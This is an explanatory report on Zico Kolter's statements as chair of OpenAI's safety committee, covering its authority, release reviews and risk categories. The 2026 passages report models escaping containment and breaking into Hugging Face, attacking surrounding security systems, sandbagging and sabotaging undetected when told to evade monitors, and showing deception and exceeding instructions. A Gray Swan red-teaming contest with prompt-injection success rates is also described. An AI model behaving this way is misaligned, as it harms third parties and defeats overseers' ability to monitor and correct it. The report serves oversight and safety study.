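# Zico Kolter's public statements as chair of OpenAI's safety committee

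## The committee and how Kolter describes its job

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. Since September 2024 he has also chaired the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety and security at the company and have the authority to hold back a new AI model they consider unsafe.

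In an Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI has also not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, was still asking for it in September 2026.

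Kolter's public remarks are one of the main sources on how the committee works. They come from press and podcast interviews and from his testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are limited as evidence because Kolter, as chair, has reasons to speak well of the committee, and he testified for OpenAI's side. But he testified under oath, and several of his interview remarks concern powers that OpenAI has also put in writing, so a reader can compare the two.

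OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board on 8 August 2024. It listed the new director's main fields as AI safety, alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and robustness (how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to manipulate it). Kolter had finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2010 and had been at Carnegie Mellon for twelve years. Kolter also had industry posts, as chief expert at Bosch and as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a startup that works on AI safety and security. According to O'Brien, Kolter was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend its launch party in 2015.

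### From advisory panel to oversight committee

The committee that Kolter joined in August 2024 was rather different from the one he chairs now. OpenAI formed it on 28 May 2024, soon after it began training its next frontier model, which was meant to be among the most capable in existence (OpenAI, 2024). It was an advisory body that would make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it. The other members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman; and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Several members were therefore reviewing work they managed. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined in June.

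The review ended that arrangement. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, listed the recommendations OpenAI was adopting, the first of which was independent governance. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, and Kolter became chair of a committee of four, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and Seligman was Sony's general counsel, so Kolter was the only member with a research career in AI. Christiano, another AI researcher, joined the committee in September 2026, according to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

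The next change came in October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring produced the two entities that matter for everything Kolter has said since. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit. OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models, is a for-profit public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. OpenAI wanted the new form to raise capital more easily, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The commitments it made to them are the restructuring agreements.

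CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation came out of the deal with about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. A stake of that size would not normally give the Foundation control, but it also owns a special class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), as long as the Foundation owns that stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors and may remove them.

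The nonprofit's board created the committee, so the agreements kept it at the Foundation when the business moved into a new corporation. Kolter, the committee's chair, is the only person besides the attorney general whom the California terms mention by name. He may not be a director of the new company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and the board's committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) included a matching condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board.

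### The powers on paper

OpenAI has described the committee's authority over releases differently in two public texts. In the September 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the committee would supervise launches "along with the full board", and that this role included "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This wording leaves unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch by themselves or would need the rest of the board, which included Altman.

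The memorandum with the California Attorney General is firmer. Paragraph 9 preserves the authority the board granted the committee in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which covers "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the whole organisation in developing and deploying models. It also commits the company and the Foundation to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Under paragraph 11, the committee may insist on steps to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Neither paragraph mentions the full board.

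Under paragraph 11, the committee may also step in "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's own thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, the published policy on which safeguards a model needs once its dangerous capabilities pass set levels. The committee could therefore stop a model that fully satisfies that policy, which leaves a good deal to the members' judgement.

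In O'Brien's paraphrase, Kolter said that the agreements largely confirm authorities the committee already had. Paragraph 11 supports this, since it begins from the premise that the committee "has and will continue to have" its power. The agreements did change who can object if that power shrinks. A board can normally rewrite its own resolution, but the Foundation must now give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear a dispute over the memorandum.

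The memorandum defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders cannot see that practice. The contract that is supposed to contain the right is not public either. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never explained how broadly it reads "safety and security", so it is unclear how far the right applies to anything that isn't clearly a model launch.

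### How a release review works

In May 2026, Kolter described the committee's routine to Matt Turck, a venture investor who hosts the MAD Podcast (also listed as Data Driven NYC). He said the committee provides governance-level oversight and takes no part in OpenAI's research. It meets with the teams that work on safety, preparedness, alignment and policy. It also holds a release review before every major model launches, in which it examines the safety evidence those teams submit.

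OpenAI's own documents describe some of that evidence. According to its 2024 announcement, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. In the announcement's example, the committee reviewed both the criteria OpenAI had used to decide whether o1, a newly released model, was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. Reviewing the criteria is useful because a model can pass a test that was too easy, and a committee that saw only the results could not tell. This review probably predates the present committee, since a preview of o1 went on sale on 12 September 2024, three days before the board signed the consent that defines the committee.

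Every item on that list starts with the people who build or test the model. According to the courtroom notes in KTVU's *Live updates*, Kolter testified in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Kolter named several teams, including safety systems (which works on guardrails), preparedness, model policy and investigations, and described their safeguards as training that makes a model "answer in the correct way" and monitoring of how people use it after release.

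The number needs some care because the public has only a reporter's note of spoken evidence, with no definition of safety work or total headcount for comparison. The trial did not test it much, since the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The list of teams may also be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, two months after the testimony. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The report matters more for the release review than an ordinary reorganisation would, because Kolter told Turck that preparedness is one of the teams the committee meets.

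A review before launch can catch a dangerous model before it reaches the public, but a model can do harm earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. Such failures fall within the committee's written remit, which includes development, but the review Kolter described takes place at the end of development. By November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's controls into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. This covers more than Kolter's description in May and is arguably closer to the remit.

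### The comparison with an audit committee

Kolter told Turck that the committee resembles the audit committee of a corporate board, and that he wished other AI companies would set up the same thing. An audit committee's directors oversee a corporation's financial reporting by questioning the executives who keep the books and the outside accountants who check them. The comparison seems to describe fairly how the safety committee spends its time, since its part-time directors also hear from specialists who report to them and repeatedly decide whether to approve something or send it back.

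But an audit committee has an outside auditor to check what the executives tell it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a corporation listed in the United States appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor examines the accounts against rules that the corporation did not write and signs an opinion that any investor can read. If the auditor could not see enough of the books, it has to say so in the opinion.

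Neither the 2024 announcement nor the California memorandum provides for an outside examiner who answers to the safety committee. The roughly 200 people in Kolter's testimony do not have that role, because they correspond to the finance department that an audit committee oversees, not to the auditor. OpenAI has long used outside testers on particular models, and in the 2024 announcement it promised more independent assessments, but as its own collaborations rather than the committee's.

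Six months after Kolter drew the comparison, OpenAI announced something closer to an auditor. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, much as the rules for accountants do. The programme is still a pilot, and the terms of access are in dispute. Altman had promised assessors "employee level" access, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the programme much more restrictive.

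Kolter's comparison holds up better on legal duties. Foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves. Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. That is stricter than any duty an audit committee has, since much of an audit committee's purpose is to protect investors. The comparison is weaker on standards, because accounting rules come from outside the corporation, whereas OpenAI writes its own safety framework. Under the 2024 arrangements, the committee approves that framework and then judges models partly by it.

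The committee differs most from an audit committee in what the public gets to see. Audit committees also deliberate in private, so the confidentiality Kolter cited is not unusual, but their work ends in published accounts with an auditor's opinion attached. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, but these are the company's statements, not the committee's findings. The restructuring agreements require the company to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, but they don't require a separate report from the committee. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that the first annual report had yet to appear. It had also found no public confirmation that the company had set up the ordinary Audit & Risk Committee that the same agreements require.

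In one respect, Kolter's committee has more power than the comparison suggests, because paragraph 11 gives it a say over whether a product goes on sale. An audit committee has no such say, though it can refuse to recommend a set of accounts and can recommend replacing executives it no longer trusts.

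## The risks Kolter says count, compared with Kolter's research

How the committee uses its discretion depends on what its members consider dangerous. Kolter has publicly listed the dangers several times, and the list has grown.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here" (threats to humanity's survival). His first example was an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as browsing or sending email) that reads malicious text on the internet and leaks data. He then mentioned the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Next he described dangers with "no real analogues in traditional security", such as models that help malicious users design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Last, he raised the effect of AI models on people, including their mental health.

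O'Brien paraphrased the remark about weights without saying what the worry was. It was most likely theft, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. Kolter had discussed theft at more length that February in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Kolter thought guarding the weights was necessary but only a small part of the problem. A competitor with ordinary customer access can collect a model's answers, train another model on them (distillation), and may then publish the copy. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because customers have to be able to use the model. Kolter admitted that this wasn't reassuring, saying "the problem is much worse than you say".

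### Four kinds of risk

In the May 2026 interview with Turck, Kolter sorted the risks into four kinds: the model's own mistakes, harmful use of a capable model, social and psychological effects, and loss of control.

Mistakes include cases where someone tricks the model. The main example is prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material an AI system reads, hoping the system will follow them. Kolter told Shlegeris that he couldn't yet let an AI answer his email, because a stranger's message might get it to send out confidential letters. Harmful use includes a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Social and psychological effects include those of a vulnerable person's relationship with a chatbot, which Kolter discussed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Guiding a Safe Future for AI* (2025). Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system,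 for instance one that keeps improving itself without limit.

Kolter distinguishes mistakes, which do harm when the model fails, from harmful use, which does harm when the model succeeds. An agent that leaks its owner's files has done its job badly, whereas a model that gives a terrorist a correct protocol is dangerous because it does what its user asked and does it well. As models improve, they should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but harmful use gets worse.

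Social risks seem to be the latest addition. In February 2025, Kolter gave Shlegeris three stages of concern: manipulation by third parties, malicious users, and loss of control. By October, in the first part of its podcast with Kolter, Carnegie Mellon University listed four categories, one covering jobs, the economy and mental health. The comparison is weak evidence, because Shlegeris had asked about threats at successive stages of AI development, a question poorly suited to harms that already exist. But between February and October, the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, which made the subject hard to leave out.

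Kolter also told Shlegeris that the three stages "will evolve in exactly that order", and that systems running only inside AI companies would not become the main worry in the very near future. Both forecasts look doubtful after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models. He also said that people should work on all three stages at once because the later ones would do so much more harm, and that advice holds up better.

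### What the Preparedness Framework covers

Kolter conceded to Turck that the Preparedness Framework covers only some of these risks and that OpenAI leaves others to separate policies. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

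A capability gets onto that list only if the harm from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

These criteria suit harmful use very well, and two of the three tracked capabilities fall under it. Loss of control is partly covered, because self-improvement has thresholds, but OpenAI only studies several related abilities without setting thresholds for them, such as replicating without human help, underperforming on purpose in safety tests, and undermining safeguards. Mistakes have no category of their own, since an error such as an agent leaking a customer's file is far less severe than the criteria require. Robustness counts as a safeguard,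 because OpenAI can argue that a dangerous capability is safe to release if malicious users cannot use it.

The framework almost entirely excludes social and psychological effects. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same revision because it did not meet the criteria. The company now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (its public rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It says it is still studying emotional well-being. With so many users, harm to mental health could in principle add up to thousands of serious cases, but it would probably still fail the fifth criterion if it built up slowly, one person at a time. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the revision's clearer categories while others had concerns.

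A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly fills this gap. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European law, and it uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, with three tiers of capability for the latter. By manipulation it mainly means influence operations and election interference, rather than a lonely user's dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

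In a release review, the committee can compare a model's skill at cyberattacks with a written threshold. If members thought a new chatbot would damage people's mental health, they would have no such threshold and would have to rely on their own judgement, which paragraph 11 of the California memorandum allows.

The framework's boundaries may soon change. In August, OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. These changes concern cyberattacks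 and models that escape control, so they probably won't do much about social risks.

### From a mathematical guarantee to public testing

Kolter's earlier research dealt with a much simpler version of the problem of tricked models. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "bus". An attacker can usually make the classifier answer wrongly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Certified robustness was an attempt to end this cycle by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

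Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked on a method that others had already proposed and proved exactly how much it can guarantee. The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't move many of the votes. If the winning class was far enough ahead, it still wins. The guaranteed radius is

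R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. R is a distance between pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes the picture by less than R, g gives the same answer.

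Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and the other 10 percent "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. If an attacker changed 100 pixels by 16 steps each on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, g would still label the image "cat".

More noise raises σ, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12 percent at a radius of 3. They also had to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

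There is no such guarantee for a chatbot's conduct, and the theorem's conditions help explain why. It requires a fixed list of classes so that "the same answer" has a clear meaning, but a chatbot can write anything. It also requires a measure of distance on which small changes shouldn't matter, but adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and an attacker who plants a whole paragraph in a web page isn't making a small change. Even a proof that a chatbot's answer stays the same would not show that the answer was acceptable. A filter that only sorts messages into allowed and forbidden is a classifier, so one could perhaps certify it against a few altered words, but that would not guarantee what an agent does with someone's email account.

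According to OpenAI, Kolter's team showed in 2023 that the safeguards of existing language models could be bypassed. Developers have to rely on tests such as red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A test that finds no successful attack shows only that those particular attackers failed, so red teaming is more informative when many people take part.

Gray Swan, the company Kolter co-founded, ran an exercise of this sort from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It published the results with the UK AI Security Institute as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models from the leading developers and used simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as working as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Participants did not know which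 model they faced. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. The average success rate per user session was 12.7 percent. It was 5.7 percent when participants attacked through the conversation itself and 27.1 percent when they planted the attack in material the agent would read. Planted attacks aimed at leaking confidential information worked in 29.8 percent of sessions. Such an attack closely resembles the first example Kolter gave O'Brien, an agent that reads malicious text and leaks data.

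Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, and with ten tries most models broke them on nearly all behaviours. These rates are high partly because Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked. They are a better guide to what a determined attacker can do than to how often a model will break its rules for an ordinary user.

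### Do larger models become more robust?

Kolter told Turck that when a model is bad at something, developers can usually wait for the next model to be better, but that robustness had not improved this way. "You can't just sort of trust models to get safer by getting bigger," he said, according to a transcript in *AI 行业热点* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of AI news. According to Kolter, larger models don't become robust unless developers train them for it.

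The competition mostly supports the first half of this claim. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. Two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities but very different robustness. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Across all the models, the more capable ones tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but Gray Swan's researchers thought this pattern too inconsistent to rely on. Even a strong pattern would not prove that size itself helps, since developers of newer models may also have done more safety training.

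The second half of the claim, that training produces robustness, is harder to check because the competition did not compare training methods. The difference between o3-mini and o4-mini must come from something other than capability, and training is the obvious candidate. Shlegeris also mentioned a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, that Gray Swan had trained to be very robust. But Gray Swan sells robustness products, so an outside test would be more convincing.

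The competition's models date from early 2025, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. Constantin reported that OpenAI now monitors every token that Astra produces when it uses tools, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. OpenAI would have less reason to do this if good behaviour simply came with greater capability. However, the monitoring checks for worrying activity in general and does not measure how easily an outsider can trick the model, so it is consistent with Kolter's claim but does not test it.

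### How well the research fits the list

Kolter's research most closely fits the problem of tricked models. It also bears on harmful use, since the 2023 work was about safeguards against it and Kolter co-authored AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will pursue malicious goals. This work is about whether safeguards hold. Determining how much a model would help someone build a weapon is a separate question that depends more on biologists and security specialists.

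In February 2025, Kolter told Shlegeris that he did not do much academic work on loss of control, that it had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him, and that he was perhaps "late to the game". He thought that more robust models would be easier to control, but that this was not a full solution. His research may have changed since then.

Social and psychological effects are even further from Kolter's research. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, mentions no research on them, and in it Kolter offered his expertise in "AI safety and robustness".

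Kolter's public remarks cover more subjects than his research, but they lean towards the subjects he studies. In Turck's chapter list for the May 2026 interview, the four kinds of risk take up about four minutes, while Gray Swan, attacks, defences and the security of agents take up about 21. But Turck presumably chose many of the questions, and the Carnegie Mellon podcast spent more time on deepfakes, privacy, bias and emotional attachment to chatbots.

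Kolter told Shlegeris that companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, since nobody will buy an agent that occasionally publishes its owner's financial records. The commercial pressure to prevent psychological harm is weaker, because people may keep paying for a chatbot they have grown attached to. A safety committee is probably most useful where commercial pressure is weakest, but Kolter's own research offers the least help there. Christiano, who researches alignment, partly makes up for this on loss of control. None of the committee's known members has a background in psychology or medicine.

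## Whether the committee can stop a release, and whether it has

Kolter has disclosed a little more each time he has spoken about delaying models. In November 2025 he told O'Brien that the committee could do things like "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it ever had. In an interview in early May 2026, he said that a delay usually begins with an email or memo asking for more information, but again did not say how many there had been.

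Kolter testified under oath on 12 May that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, and that this "wound up actually causing a delay". Not For Private Gain also paraphrases him as testifying that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

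The words "sort of" suggest that the line between a formal delay request and a pointed question isn't sharp. If the committee asks for data that take three weeks to collect, the model may wait three weeks even if nobody formally requests a delay. So the figure of two probably understates how often the committee has slowed a launch. But some of the questions may have been routine, and a launch that slips while a team looks up an answer is weak evidence that the committee is willing to object. The two requests presumably came within twenty months of Kolter becoming chair, but there is no public count of release reviews to compare them with.

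### Testimony for the defence

Kolter gave this evidence in Musk v. Altman, where OpenAI's lawyers called him as a defence witness. Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He later accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business that enriched them and of pursuing profit at the expense of safety. In closing, according to KTVU, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit still controlled the for-profit. Kolter's evidence that a nonprofit committee had held up the for-profit's products supported that argument.

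Delays that OpenAI accepted without complaint were about the most helpful thing to the company that Kolter could report. Musk's lawyers could have called the committee decorative if it had never delayed anything, or used a fight with management over a launch to argue that management wanted to ship unsafe models.

This isn't a reason to think the testimony is false. The witness gave a specific number, two, that could be checked against committee minutes, and I would be surprised if someone under oath got it badly wrong.

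"No pushback" is softer evidence, because it depends on what Kolter counts as pushback and on whether executives' complaints reached him.

In live notes from the trial, KTVU's reporter recorded no cross-examination of Kolter and didn't mention the delays. The reporter did record Musk's lawyer questioning Altman at length about honesty, and asking another OpenAI witness about a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. According to the notes, Altman was still answering questions at 12:43 p.m. and Kolter had finished by 1:18, so Kolter was probably on the stand for half an hour at most. Live notes leave a lot out, and Musk's lawyers may well have asked about the delays. But the quoted testimony doesn't include a model, date or length of delay, and because the verdict was based on time limits, the court never had to decide how much weight to give the testimony.

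Not For Private Gain, a group generally critical of OpenAI, went through the restructuring agreements point by point and marked the provision on halting releases "compliant", citing only Kolter's testimony. For several related provisions, it could only presume compliance. The "compliant" grade seems slightly generous, because the provision concerns a power to require things and Kolter testified about requests.

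### Asking for a delay and ordering one

Kolter used the word "request" to describe the committee's power over releases, both to O'Brien and in court. Other descriptions are stronger. The restructuring agreements let the committee require safeguards and halt a release, and O'Brien's article uses the word "halt". OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that February, wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

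The mild wording may just reflect how directors usually speak to executives. They rarely give orders, and executives seldom treat a request as optional when it comes from people who could compel them. Kolter also mentioned delay requests to O'Brien as an example of what the committee could do, so he wasn't setting out the limits of its authority. But the difference between a request and a requirement would matter if the company ever refused a request. The committee would then have to decide whether to make it a requirement. If the company defied a requirement, it would be breaking a commitment to two attorneys general.

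OpenAI's published procedure suggests that a request is the normal course. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Not For Private Gain points out that the framework predates the restructuring and doesn't reflect the committee's power to require safeguards.

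The lack of pushback has two plausible explanations. Perhaps everyone at OpenAI accepts that the committee can hold a model, so a request is enough. Teams that expect hard questions would then fix problems before the review, and the committee would rarely need to insist. Or perhaps the committee has only asked for things the company was happy to give, such as a few extra days or another test run, on models whose launch dates didn't matter much.

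Kolter's testimony is consistent with both. It would help most to know which models the requests concerned. OpenAI would lose far more by holding back a flagship model while a rival prepares its own launch than by holding back a minor update. One model to ask about is GPT-5.3-Codex, because some critics claim that its release broke California's AI safety law. If the committee asked to delay that model, it was acting on a release that outsiders also saw as a problem.

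The length of each delay and what changed during it matter for the same reason. If OpenAI added a safeguard to a model during a delay, the committee probably improved the model, but if it added only paperwork, the members may just have needed more time to read. OpenAI could probably disclose this about models it has already launched without revealing much of commercial value. Not For Private Gain has asked it to say when and how the committee used its authority. Christiano, on joining the committee, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders still have only Kolter's word about the two requests.

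So far, the testimony supports only the conclusion that the committee can slow a launch when the company doesn't strongly object. It leaves open what would happen if the company did.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's two most prominent release decisions of autumn 2026 came after the testimony, so neither can be among the two formal delay requests.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. A spokesperson quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, said it had been "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". In a post on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It judged the resulting safeguards sufficient for release, though only a small group of testers would get the most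 advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first.

The committee's judgement should have counted for more than usual on this release. Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the Preparedness Framework didn't specify the safeguards that a model with that rating would need. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them instead.

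The evidence was also mixed. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in one test, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

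But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence or asked for more time.

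OpenAI's public account doesn't show which happened. The post of 1 September and the safety overview both use "we" for the company's decisions, and neither names the committee. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra, but didn't show how the committee had used that authority. The article added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

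The committee presumably held its usual release review for Astra and let the launch go ahead. There is no record of whether it contributed to the weeks of delay, but the reasons OpenAI gave are enough to explain the delay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision, saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

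The "bar" was probably a standard for alignment. The Preparedness Framework does not track deception as a capability, but OpenAI's 1 September post had called for a very high standard of alignment in models with Astra's cyber capabilities. A model that could break into well-protected systems and tended to exceed its instructions would be a natural one to hold back.

The public explanations attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said OpenAI had "chosen" not to release the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral", but Jackson was objecting to a private company making such a decision at all, so the word doesn't show whether the committee or management made it.

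If management withdrew the model before a release review, the committee had nothing to stop, and the case would be good evidence only that OpenAI's own tests can end a launch. If the committee's objections ended the launch, this would be the most consequential known use of its power. OpenAI would have had some reason to mention it, since Not For Private Gain asked for such examples that same month. OpenAI's silence therefore suggests a management decision, but only weakly, because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential and OpenAI might have said nothing either way.

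### Training and internal use

Kolter's statements about delay all concern releases, but a model can be dangerous before it is released. Ray reported that Jain, discussing GPT-6.1 Astra, said OpenAI wanted its development work to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

The committee's written remit includes development, and the OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". Its power over training runs is less clear. The strongest measure named in the California memorandum is halting a release, and the company could argue that stopping a run goes further. The committee could answer that pausing a run is one of the steps it may require to reduce a risk, and that its approval right covers the company's actions on safety. The committee seems to have the better argument, but the unpublished contract may settle the matter.

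Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee should also have a say in how OpenAI trains models like Astra. The committee oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were the visible decision-makers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and some larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Its account of the restart does not mention the committee. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, from a briefing on the new controls. Glaese said "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development".

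Part-time directors couldn't run those controls day to day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity. The committee could more usefully decide in advance what should trigger a pause and what evidence the company needs before resuming.

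Internal use is a more natural point for a committee decision because it resembles a small release. OpenAI put Astra through alignment tests that could block its use, then restricted access for a period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk also treats internal deployment separately. If the committee reviews models only before external release, employees may have worked with a model for weeks before the committee first examines it, and the committee might never formally review a model that the company keeps for internal use.

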